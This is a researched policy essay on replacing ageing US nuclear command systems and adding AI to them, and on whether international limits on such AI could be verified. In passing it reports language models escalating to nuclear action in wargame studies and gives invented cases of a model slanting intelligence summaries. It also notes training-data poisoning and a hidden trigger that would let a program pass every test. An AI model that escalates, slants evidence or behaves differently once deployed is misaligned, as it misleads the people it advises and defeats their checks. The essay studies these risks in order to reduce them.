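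Perrow also thought that extra warnings and safeguards could make matters worse because they add complexity. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

A more optimistic group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises the features they found these organisations shared. Leaders put safety first, several independent channels back each other up, people close to a problem have the authority to act on it, and staff train constantly and learn from near-misses. On this view, a well-run organisation can make up for the weaknesses of the people in it.

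In *Limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons and identified three limits on how safe such organisations can be. Redundant safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. Tight coupling lets one failure spread quickly to other systems. And people inside the organisation protect their own interests, which limits how much they learn from accidents. Sagan uncovered several previously unknown near-accidents and ended up closer to Perrow. But according to a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the military had done worse than people knew, yet better than they had any right to expect, which is a concession to the optimists.

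Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that readers can take the near-misses Sagan documented as proof of either luck or strong defences. They also criticise Perrow for classing nuclear weapons and early warning among the complex, tightly coupled technologies, when no nuclear weapon had exploded by accident in more than 60 years. Perrow rated manufacturing as much safer, though it includes oil refineries and chemical plants, which have many accidents. They conclude that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs, not to whole industries. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time.

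The point about design is persuasive, but the record of no accidental explosions is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if the chance of one had been 1 percent every year, there would have been a 55 percent chance of 60 years without one. Sixty years without an explosion is therefore not enough to distinguish a very safe system from one that most people would consider intolerable.

Both theories grew out of systems in operation, so applying them to a long changeover is an inference. Perrow's theory is easy to extend, since the overlap adds interactions that operators have not met before. The optimistic theory also gives some reason to worry. Leveson and colleagues list stable technical processes and technical expertise among the features of highly reliable organisations, and a changeover disturbs both. Launch crews and maintainers have to learn new equipment, and many of the lessons they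 took from past near-misses concern machines that are about to be retired. A believer in high reliability could therefore accept that the overlap is unusually risky and still think that good management can get a country through it. GAO found that the Sentinel programme lacked a risk plan, and this is more worrying on the optimistic theory than on Perrow's because, if the optimistic theory is right, such plans work.

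### AI outside the nuclear network

A government could keep machine learning out of its nuclear command network and still have AI shape a nuclear decision. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes this argument most fully in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. The argument concerns nearby systems: intelligence sensors, conventional weapons, information networks and the language models that staff use to summarise or analyse material. Their output can reach people who advise on nuclear decisions, and those people may not know that AI helped produce it.

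An invented case shows how this could happen. During a crisis, an image-recognition program wrongly labels a column of trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst reports them as possible launchers. A colleague uses a language model to condense that report and twenty others into one page, and the model drops the word "possible". Officers on a threat assessment conference read the page, then see an ambiguous track on a radar that contains no AI. They are readier to believe the track because they have just read that the enemy is moving its launchers. An inspector who searched the nuclear network for AI would find none. If another agency had used the same image program, the officers might also mistake one error for two sources in agreement.

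Shanahan presents this as a danger to investigate and does not claim that it has already distorted a nuclear decision. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how other AI output could reach nuclear decision-makers. He also warns that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

Experts disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear command systems. Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a workshop that year thought AI was already there, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of the disagreement is probably over the definition of AI, since the workshop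 report includes older rule-based software.

Shanahan does not single out the overlap of old and new systems, and hidden inputs could also mislead users of an all-new network. But the workshop report gives a reason to expect more hidden inputs during a transition. Its participants judged that much of the American nuclear network was too old to run AI in operations, while the training, wargames and intelligence work around it might be ready. If so, AI will spread first through the systems that feed the nuclear network, where nuclear safety rules may not apply. Old message formats could also keep inputs hidden, since a format from the 1980s probably has no field for recording that a model wrote part of the text.

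### Digital links and shared satellites

Old equipment has protected the American network from hackers because of how it is wired, not because old computers are hard to hack. Lin reports that many senior officers considered the cyber threat to the existing network "fairly minimal", and attributes this to its dedicated point-to-point lines, which have few routes in from outside. Even new components have been fairly safe when engineers connected them to those lines.

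The Pentagon is moving from dedicated lines to a network that uses internet protocols, a shift the head of Strategic Command described in 2014. Dumbacher and Stoutland examined 46 programmes connected with American nuclear modernisation and found that 41 were adding or upgrading digital components and 11 included automation or machine learning. Those 11 range from an automatic backup-power switch for Minuteman to software that analyses missile-warning data, so the count alone is a poor measure of risk.

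Mixing old and new systems adds to the danger from hacking, though much of that danger would persist in an all-new network. Engineers who built computers for isolated networks had little reason to protect them from remote attack. Connecting such a computer to a modern system may let an intruder reach it, and it stays exposed until it is taken out of service.

Lin cites a GAO report in which testers used fairly simple tools to take control of American weapons systems under development, mostly without being noticed. The testers were human, and the report covered weapons in general. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models can find previously unknown software flaws and break into corporate networks without human help. If anyone knows how well these models would do against a nuclear network, that information is secret.

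An intrusion can be dangerous even if it does no damage. Spies and saboteurs get into a network in the same ways, as Lin points out, so a government that discovers an intruder in its nuclear systems cannot tell which it is until the intruder acts. In a crisis, the government might assume the intruder is there for sabotage.

Some warning satellites raise a similar problem because they are dual-use, detecting launches of both long-range nuclear missiles and the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. An enemy in a conventional war might attack one to protect its own missiles from detection. The government that owns the satellite could see this as an attempt to blind it before a nuclear strike. This would be inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act escalates a conflict in a way nobody intended. Chatham House's *Entanglement of Conventional and Nuclear Command and Control*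 draws on work by the physicist James Acton to describe the same risk for communications satellites, radars and transmitters.

Dumbacher and Stoutland found that nearly half of the programmes they reviewed would serve both nuclear and conventional forces. The military is also interested in renting capacity on commercial satellites. Shabbir (2026), in *Hybridizing nuclear command, control and communications systems puts space infrastructure at risk*, contrasts such arrangements with the original nuclear space systems, which governments built to be secret, sovereign and insulated from outside influence. Old equipment may slow the move to commercial satellites, because many military satellite terminals cannot receive commercial data.

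More satellites make the warning network harder to blind, but Schneider, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, worries about the centres that process the data. There are few of them, and they serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker who secretly altered the data there could do more harm than one who shut a centre down.

### When a mixture is safer

People less worried about the overlap reply that two different systems can catch each other's mistakes. An old radar computer and a new machine-learning program are unlikely to fail in the same way, so a fault in one can show up as a disagreement with the other. Financial Cryptography's *Normal Accident Theory* (2004), which relays an article about Perrow's book, notes that Perrow himself used missile early warning as an example of independent, redundant systems that give operators plenty of information.

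Sagan's point about hidden common-mode failures weakens this reply but does not refute it. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn considers whether more guards make a nuclear plant safer. He notes that Sagan's reasoning shows only that planners should think carefully before adding layers, not that the extra layers fail to help.

Whether a mixture of old and new systems helps depends largely on how engineers connect them. Suppose that a sensor, a computer and a display each work correctly on 99 days in 100, and that their faults are independent. If old and new parts are mixed in one chain and data have to pass through all three, a fault in any part can spoil the result, and the chain works on only about 97 days in 100. If a complete old chain and a complete new chain run side by side instead, both will be faulty on the same day only about 9 days in 10,000. On roughly 6 days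 in 100, one will be right and the other wrong, and the operators will have a chance to see the difference, provided they have time to work out which to believe.

Lin recommends running old and new components in parallel for an extended period, with staff checking the new outputs against the old ones. The old network has never failed catastrophically, and it would take decades to gain comparable experience with its replacement. Lin admits that running both would be expensive and difficult.

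From what is public, the American programme looks more like a single chain with parts of different ages, since one processing system serves several generations of sensor. In 2020, Dumbacher and Stoutland repeated a GAO warning that the ground system for the new Next-Gen OPIR warning satellites might not be ready when the first satellite was. Planners intended that ground system to use machine learning. If it is late, a new satellite may have to send its data through older equipment for a while.

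*The Next Generation NC3 Enterprise*, a policy brief from the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to rejecting outright the case against mixing. It compares three plans for the American network from about 2030 to 2080: upgrading the existing network, replacing it with an entirely new one, or combining the two. It recommends the combination, to keep the strengths of the existing network and gain resilience from new sensors and communications. This recommendation is a judgement about design that is not supported by failure rates, but the same is true of most of the case against mixing.

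Lin's test for running the two systems in parallel is that the new one should do what the old one would have done in the same situation. But governments are buying new sensors partly to detect things that the old ones miss, so some disagreements will mean that the new system is working. Lin's other proposal avoids this problem. Designers would define the few functions that a president cannot do without, such as a secure connection to the forces, and build a simple, independent backup that performs only those. The backup would have to keep working when the main network failed, but it would not have to match that network's assessment of a faint heat signal.

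## The case for replacing ageing systems quickly and using AI

The officers who run American nuclear forces accept that moving from old equipment to new carries risks, but they think keeping the old equipment longer is riskier. On this view, the risks of using old and new systems together are manageable.

General Cotton made this case to Congress in March 2025, when he led Strategic Command. The Congressional Research Service reports that he worried delays could damage the credibility of the American deterrent, and he was already working to reduce the risks of the changeover. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, sounded more relaxed in August 2026. Defense Daily's *Correll Confident In 'Graceful Transition' From Minuteman III To Sentinel* reports that he expected the switch between the missiles to go smoothly.

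### Why modernisers fear delay

The simplest argument for replacing old systems is that equipment wears out, and it applies whether or not the new systems use AI. Operators may know an old system's usual faults, but a fifty-year-old capacitor can fail in ways they have never seen, and the factory that made it may have closed. GAO's findings about Minuteman's electrical parts support this argument.

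Modernisers also say that the network was built for different threats. Its designers expected Soviet missiles to be launched from deep inside Soviet territory. Hays says it now has to deal with others, including Chinese weapons that threaten satellites, Russian hypersonic missiles, and regional crises involving North Korea or India and Pakistan. At a symposium covered by Salem (2026) in *STRATCOM*, Correll gave a similar list and added cyberattacks, radio interference and weak supply chains. He also said that decisions made now would serve the country for 50 to 70 years. That is a reason to start soon but also to take care, because a design mistake could last just as long.

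The argument for AI is mostly about data. In 2024 Cotton warned that "terabytes of data" would "hit the floor" if his command kept working the old way. Major General Ty Neuman, who plans future programmes for the Air Force's nuclear forces, told a conference in 2025 that anyone who ignored AI was "going to lose". He wanted software to pick the fastest and safest route for a president's order when an enemy might have compromised some of the communication links. Both remarks appear in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

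*Whither Skynet?* by O'Brien (2019), a critic of automated launch, gives a historical example of the data problem. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were already there. Software that matched the photographs in time might have made the commanders more cautious.

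The arguments for replacing old systems quickly and for using AI support different purchases. A new cable or radio fixes the problem of worn parts with or without machine learning, and Sentinel may turn out to be a replacement with little AI. Someone could therefore support replacing the old hardware quickly but want to wait before adding AI. The Pentagon's priorities already look somewhat like this. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that AI for nuclear operations is "taking a back seat" to AI for planning, intelligence and office work, although work on cybersecurity for the nuclear network continues.

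### A time budget for a 30-minute flight

Modernisers often say that AI would give leaders more time. Blair's timeline for a Russian ICBM is one way to check this. The minutes in the table are his, and the last column is a judgement about what software could change.

| Step | Minutes after launch | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the motors | 0–1 | No, because the missile has to burn long enough to be seen |
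| Warning crews report how confident they are | 1–4 | Yes |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | Slightly, because people still have to get to a phone |
| The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options | 9–10 | Slightly |
| The president deliberates, while radars pick up the missile | 10–17 | Only by cutting the deliberation |
| The president gives a code and the Pentagon sends the order | 17–20 | Partly |
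| Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and fire | 20–22 | Only by removing human checks |
| ICBMs leave their silos in a preset sequence | 22–27 | No |

Designers made some of these steps slow on purpose. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes how two officers in a Minuteman launch centre had to turn their keys at the same moment, on switches 12 feet apart, so that nobody could do it alone. They then needed a second "vote" from another launch centre or an aircraft. Hays likewise says that the electronic locks on warheads deliberately add friction, to give people a last chance to catch an error. Software could remove that friction, but people would then lose that chance.

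If AI halved the time for the two steps that involve the most data handling, the warning crews' first report and the sending of the order, each would fall from three minutes to one and a half. This is a generous assumption, and nobody has published a test of it. The briefing would end at minute 8.5 instead of 10, and the president could wait until minute 18.5 instead of 17 to decide, so deliberation time would grow from seven minutes to ten. Lewis estimates in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president would have only two or three minutes, which the same saving would at least double.

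Minutes saved after the president's decision are more useful than minutes saved before it. Faster reports from the warning crews give the president longer to think about a satellite detection that no radar has confirmed, but a faster order lets the president wait longer for the radars. In Blair's timeline, the radars may not detect the missile until minute 15, two minutes before the deadline. A faster order would extend that to three and a half minutes. Neuman's plan for routing messages may therefore do more to help a president avoid a mistake than an AI that detects missiles.

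Better accuracy could matter more than either. If software helps a crew recognise a false alarm by minute 4, nobody has to call the president. Hays also suggests that clearer warning data would leave time for longer conferences with more people. The time budget does not show whether AI would make the data clearer.

### Where the saved minutes would go

Faster weapons could offset the time saved. On Blair's schedule, the steps before and after deliberation take 20 minutes. Saving three minutes would still leave 17, which is too long if a submarine-launched missile arrives in 15. Crews would probably skip some steps in such an emergency, but faster software alone would not make launch on warning workable.

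AI would help even less against some other weapons. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their whole flight. AI would then have no warning data to process. Only better sensors, or forces that can survive the attack, would help.

O'Brien disputes the idea that new weapons always shorten warning. Russia's Avangard, a glider that a rocket carries to very high speed, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary ICBM warhead, so it gives leaders more time. But its changing course makes the target harder to predict, and because it flies lower, ground radars would probably detect it later. A president might therefore have more minutes in total but fewer after ground radar had confirmed the attack.

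Cotton's own example of saving time involves a slower crisis. He said that if a president asked for a new plan, he would like to come back with options in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. That saving is far larger than any in the table, but a president facing incoming missiles would mostly choose from prepared options. Faster planning would matter more in a confrontation lasting hours or days, which Chambers and colleagues also count as a source of time pressure. The president could use the extra hours to think, or could act sooner. Better software might make either easier, and the choice would depend on procedures and personalities.

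### The proposal for an automated response

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, took the argument about time much further in 2019. In *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were shrinking the time to respond so much that modernising the old network might not be enough. They suggested that the United States might need an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs" its nuclear forces. The president would choose the responses before any attack, and the system would then assess the attack, pick the matching response and send the order.

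They offered this as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces better able to survive a first strike, such as ICBMs moved by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or it could place missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin said they were more concerned about the shrinking time to respond than about which option the country chose. They also admitted that AI had many failures and that a machine could not learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way one had learned the board game Go.

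The reaction was mostly hostile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. Critics had paid less attention to the other three options, but the original article did say that the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the threat, so the Bulletin's description was close to accurate.

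*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) sets out a more detailed version. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up warning and remind the president of the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would carry out that choice itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary. The system would keep the rule of dual phenomenology. Several differently designed algorithms would also have to agree before any data moved forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

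Those safeguards would use up much of the time that the machine is supposed to save. Against an ICBM, the radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 of Blair's timeline. An automatic system that waited for them could send its order only about two to seven minutes before the president's deadline at minute 17, and only by removing the president's deliberation. If the algorithms disagreed, the system might save no time at all. Requiring them to agree would also give less protection than it seems to if developers had trained them all on the same simulated attacks, because they might all make the same mistake.

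O'Brien objected to the proposal on different grounds. Unlike a Go player, who can see every stone on the board, a commander in a war relies on sensors, and an enemy feeds them false data and then destroys some of them. O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would cope with this better than a person. He also thought there were cheaper ways to protect the president's ability to respond, such as mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air, or sealed orders for submarine captains who lose contact with the government, as Britain has.

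Lowther replied that critics expect AI to be perfect even though people under stress also make many mistakes. That is a fair point about standards, but showing that a machine is better than a stressed president would require measuring how often each is wrong, and there is no record of real nuclear attacks to measure either against.

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that automation would strengthen deterrence. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to react to an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. In some versions, Russia backed its nuclear threats with an automated launch system. Respondents found those threats somewhat more credible than other explicit nuclear threats, although the results were inconsistent. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, which they call incredibly dangerous. The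 threats in their scenario were also meant to help an invasion succeed, so the results only indirectly support using automation to deter an attack.

No senior American officer quoted in this debate wants an automated launch system. Shanahan, then a serving general, was enthusiastic about military AI in general but called nuclear command the "one area where I pause", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). Cotton said that AI must never make the decision and that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, who oversees nuclear policy for the Air Force staff, said in 2025 that the decision would always belong to a person, the president. The proposal still shows where the argument about speed leads if nothing else limits it.

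### Three ways to change over

People who agree that the old network must be replaced disagree about how to do it. Lowther wanted a complete redesign because he doubted that swapping individual components would save enough time. A redesign would avoid untested connections between old and new parts. But if the government switched everything over at once, every undiscovered fault would enter service on the same day, with no other system to fall back on. The old network would also have to keep running until then, so old and new systems would operate together for less time, but the government would still have to pay to maintain old equipment for decades.

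Running the old and new networks in parallel, as Lin recommended, is safer because staff can return to the old one if the new one fails, but it is also the most expensive method. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the military must already sustain old missiles, submarines, bombers and command systems while it develops and deploys new ones. Full parallel running would add a second set of crews for some of that equipment. It would also keep the most worn parts in use for longer, and they make a poor backup if they are close to failing.

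The United States is mostly replacing its network piece by piece. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024), Chris Adams of Northrop Grumman compared this to grabbing the next ring in a playground before letting go of the last. This method spreads the cost and limits how much can go wrong at once. But each new piece must connect to older ones, and the government may never test the complete network.

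AI would probably arrive in the same gradual way. In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) identified 99 American nuclear command systems from public sources and asked experts which could plausibly use deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI. The experts picked about 39 percent, many of them radios and signal processors. At the same share, a network of 240 systems would have about 93 candidates. None of the designers Reiner and Wehsener spoke to said they planned to use deep learning in these systems.

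Reiner and Wehsener worried about how errors would add up. Suppose that each of the 93 systems gave a wrong output once in 1,000 uses, independently of the others. If each system were used once, there would be about a 9 percent chance of at least one wrong output. Most such errors would be harmless, such as a radio picking a poor frequency. But an office that approves one system at a time might never calculate the combined risk.

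Adams's image suggests a compromise in which each new piece could run beside the old one before taking over, with longer trials for warning and launch orders than for maintenance records. This would cost less than duplicating the whole network and would still let staff compare results. It would not test how all the new pieces behave together, so the government would also need to exercise the whole network.

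### Objections to haste

Critics reply that hurrying has already gone badly. The Pentagon partly blamed an unrealistic schedule for Sentinel's troubles. Hays describes a similar risk in space, where the military is buying new satellites faster than it can settle how to certify them for nuclear use. Certification is a formal check that a system will do exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. The SBIRS satellites went through it, but many of the newer satellites that might contribute warning data have not, and Hays asks how much weight a president should give that data. He recommends putting resilience ahead of speed.

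Machine learning makes certification harder. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees uses for it in maintenance and planning, but argues that some of its risks come from the nature of the technology. If so, longer testing would reduce those risks but not remove them. Reiner and Wehsener add that Silicon Valley's habit of learning from quick failures does not suit nuclear weapons, because there are no second attempts.

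Modernisers can fairly answer that every system in the old network was once untried too. A new system can build a record only by running, and even then exercises cannot reproduce a nuclear attack. This is a good reason to build replacements early, but not to rely on them early. A government that started sooner could run the new equipment alongside the old for several years before depending on it, whereas one that started late might run out of parts for the old equipment and have to switch before the new equipment was ready.

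## The case for limits on AI, and whether limits can be verified

People who want limits on AI in nuclear command mostly accept that worn cables and radios need replacing. They object mainly to software that helps judge whether an attack is under way or how to respond. A promise to keep AI out of launch decisions reassures a rival government only if that government has some reason to believe it.

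### What the limits would forbid

"Keeping AI out of nuclear weapons" can mean three different things. A ban on automated launch would forbid any system that could order or fire a weapon without a person's decision, such as the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. A ban on AI advice would also keep machine learning out of what leaders and their advisers see, including attack assessments, intelligence summaries and rankings of strike options. Task-by-task approval would forbid nothing in advance, but somebody would have to assess each use before it entered service. Assessors might approve a program that predicts pump failures but reject one that estimates the chance of an attack.

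Much of the case for going beyond a launch ban concerns training data, since programs can train only on simulated attacks. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), a brief from the Arms Control Association, a Washington non-profit, warns that a program trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, a fault known as overfitting. It might then mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out attack. An enemy could also secretly tamper with the training data. Even a failed attempt could be dangerous, because a state that wrongly believed it had corrupted its rival's software might take risks it would otherwise avoid.

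Experiments with language models provide weaker evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models acted as leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and better reasoning did not prevent it. But all these models are now old, and no government proposes to put a model in charge of a country. The results are a reason to test a model before it advises anyone, but they do not show how a tool that only summarises reports would behave.

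Critics also dispute that AI would give leaders more time. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports a warning at a disarmament forum that AI could leave leaders less time to defuse a crisis. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, argued in its *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that a faster pace could weaken human oversight of both war plans and the final decision.

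### Old systems as a barrier

The Arms Control Association also wants a "firebreak" between the systems that detect an attack and those that authorise a launch, so that a person has to carry information from one to the other. In Blair's timeline people already do this, so keeping the firebreak would add no delay to the current process, although it would give up some of the minutes that automation might save. It would stop a faulty warning program from setting off a launch by itself, but a person could still pass on the program's mistake.

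The association also proposes that new command equipment should do the same jobs as the old, with the same layers of human oversight and better cybersecurity, but without extra software functions. This does not require keeping the old machines, because a dedicated line with no route in from outside can use new cable, and a two-person check can use new switches. Keeping the 1970s equipment would preserve its isolation, but also its ageing resistors and capacitors. If it failed in a crisis, staff might have to improvise an untested connection.

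### What governments have promised

The United States stated its policy in the Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and repeated it in an October 2024 framework on AI and national security. Congress added a statement of policy in its defence act for fiscal year 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes that statement. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) cites the French and British position and the understanding that Xi and Biden reached in November 2024.

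| Source of the commitment | Key words | Does it cover software that only informs a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | A person must stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the president" | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| US Congress, 2025 defence act | AI must not weaken the rule "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No, only carrying out the decision |
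| France and Britain | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No, only the decision |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" | Yes, the whole system |

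None of these texts bans AI advice, and all are hard to reconcile with fully automated launch. But fully automated launch is the easiest use of AI to give up, since no government has announced plans for it.

In June 2026, the US–China understanding was still the main agreement between rivals. Scharre and Depp called it a valuable first step that month, but described progress since 2024 as modest. The quoted words do not provide for any checks, and Biden has left office since the understanding was reached. The UN resolution cites no similar statement by Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

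American officers have meanwhile continued to adopt AI. Kimball's speech quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, because they help it analyse large streams of data. This does not necessarily break the 2022 policy, which allows AI as long as people remain involved.

### The votes at the United Nations

Mexico led the work on resolution 80/23. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the vote in the General Assembly's disarmament committee as 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France,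 Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Six of those nine have nuclear weapons. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, reports that every nuclear weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained.

France and Britain thus voted against a resolution that cites their own policy, most likely because of its scope. The resolution "demands" human control over entire command and communications systems, and urges nuclear states to publish doctrines on the subject and voluntarily tell international forums how they carry them out. A government could insist that a human make any launch decision and still reject these broader provisions. France and Britain did not oppose a broader resolution on military AI that passed the same day by 167 to 5, whereas Russia and the United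 States opposed both.

Some supporters thought the text was too weak. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in an effort to win over the nuclear states, which had "still elected to turn their back". The American delegate, speaking about disarmament generally, said the obstacle was China and Russia's refusal to engage in serious arms control, not "a shortage of conferences".

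General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments. RSIS sees this one as a useful platform for further talks, while *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, considers it limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The resolution also put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session, so the 2025 vote may not reflect how governments would vote now.

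Other talks in 2026 brought few binding results. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) describes an informal exchange in Geneva in June as the first such meeting under UN auspices. In November, separate talks on autonomous weapons ended with a plan for more talks but no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On 4 December, at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted, the 75 countries in the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on those states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

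### What "human in the loop" requires

The Arms Control Association explains that, in practice, a human in the loop has meant someone who checks and analyses information from command systems, deals with technical problems and makes the launch decision. A government could hand the checking and analysis to software, leave only the decision to a person, and still claim to have a human in the loop.

Under the older arrangement, several people handle the data before a decision, and each has a chance to notice a mistake. Kimball quotes a 2021 US government commission on AI, which described data passing from a sensor "through a series of humans" to a weapon and expected AI to automate some of the steps between. Replacing five of six people with software would keep a human in the loop but remove five of the chances to notice a mistake.

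The remaining person may also see only what the software has selected. Suppose 400 intelligence reports arrive during a crisis. Thirty suggest an enemy is preparing to attack, thirty suggest it is holding an exercise, and the rest are irrelevant. A program trained to find threats picks 20 for an adviser to read, of which 18 point to an attack and two to an exercise. The evidence was evenly balanced, but to the adviser it appears to favour an attack by nine to one. People still read every report the program selected and make the decision.

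Reviewers could catch the program's uneven filtering by reading a random tenth of the 380 rejected reports. On average they would find about three that pointed to an exercise and one that pointed to an attack, a hint of the problem. They might have time to do this in a crisis that lasted days, but not in the few minutes before a president joins a warning call.

The American and French–British wording covers "informing" a decision, but the quoted passages do not say which actions are "critical" or what the person must be able to do. An officer who glances at a summary and accepts it might satisfy the wording just as well as one who reads the reports behind it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that people who defer too readily to software (automation bias) can slip from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", where they only watch the software decide.

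A stricter rule would give the person some evidence not selected by the software, enough time to examine it, and the authority to disagree without first proving the software wrong. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

Even a strict rule about nuclear decisions would not cover some dangerous software. In a scenario from the association's 2024 brief, a program recommends targets early in a conventional war but underweights the risk of escalation. People make every decision, and none of them thinks it is a nuclear one. Officers approve a strike on a command post that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces, and the enemy takes it for the start of a nuclear attack.

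### Why rivals cannot easily check

Nuclear inspectors have usually counted or measured physical things. Fujimoto and Benz cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Their warheads were arranged differently, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, and experts from both sides could accept the reading. No such instrument exists for AI. Researchers are trying to explain how models work by examining their internal parts, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

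An inspector of warning software would first need to see the program, and few governments would show a rival something that might reveal how to attack it. If one did, the inspector could record a "hash", a short code calculated from the program's contents, and later check whether the installed program still had the same code. A match would show that nobody had changed the program, but not that it was safe, or that no other program was doing the forbidden job on another computer. The owner could also replace the program after the inspector left.

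Testing also has limitations. Testers need about 30,000 independent trials without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that a program makes a mistake less than once in 10,000 uses. The result would still apply only to situations like those in the trials. A program built to behave differently when it received a rare signal could pass every trial.

A ban on automated launch would be the easiest limit to check, because physical safeguards can partly enforce it. An inspector could in principle see that firing a missile required two people to turn keys, and that no cable let a computer bypass them. But the host would have to let foreigners into a launch centre, and the inspector would learn little about how an order reached it. A ban on AI advice would be almost impossible to check from abroad, since an adviser could use a language model on any secure computer. If AI were approved task by task,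 a government's own auditors could examine each program, but a rival government would have to trust their findings.

Any description of a half-replaced network also soon goes out of date. If each of ten components can be either old or new, there are 1,024 combinations, and a rival would need to know which one was in use. If the United States described its missile silos to Russia once a year while converting about 25 a year, each description could be out of date for about 25 silos by the time of the next one.

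Satellites can photograph silos, but they cannot detect that a technician has connected an old warning display to a new AI model that chooses which detections appear on it. That change would make the officer's job very different, yet the government could still truthfully declare that an officer assesses every warning on the display.

### Partial remedies

Because limits are hard to verify, some researchers prefer confidence-building measures, which aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation without formal limits. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, partly because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They also note that AI can change a great deal during negotiations.

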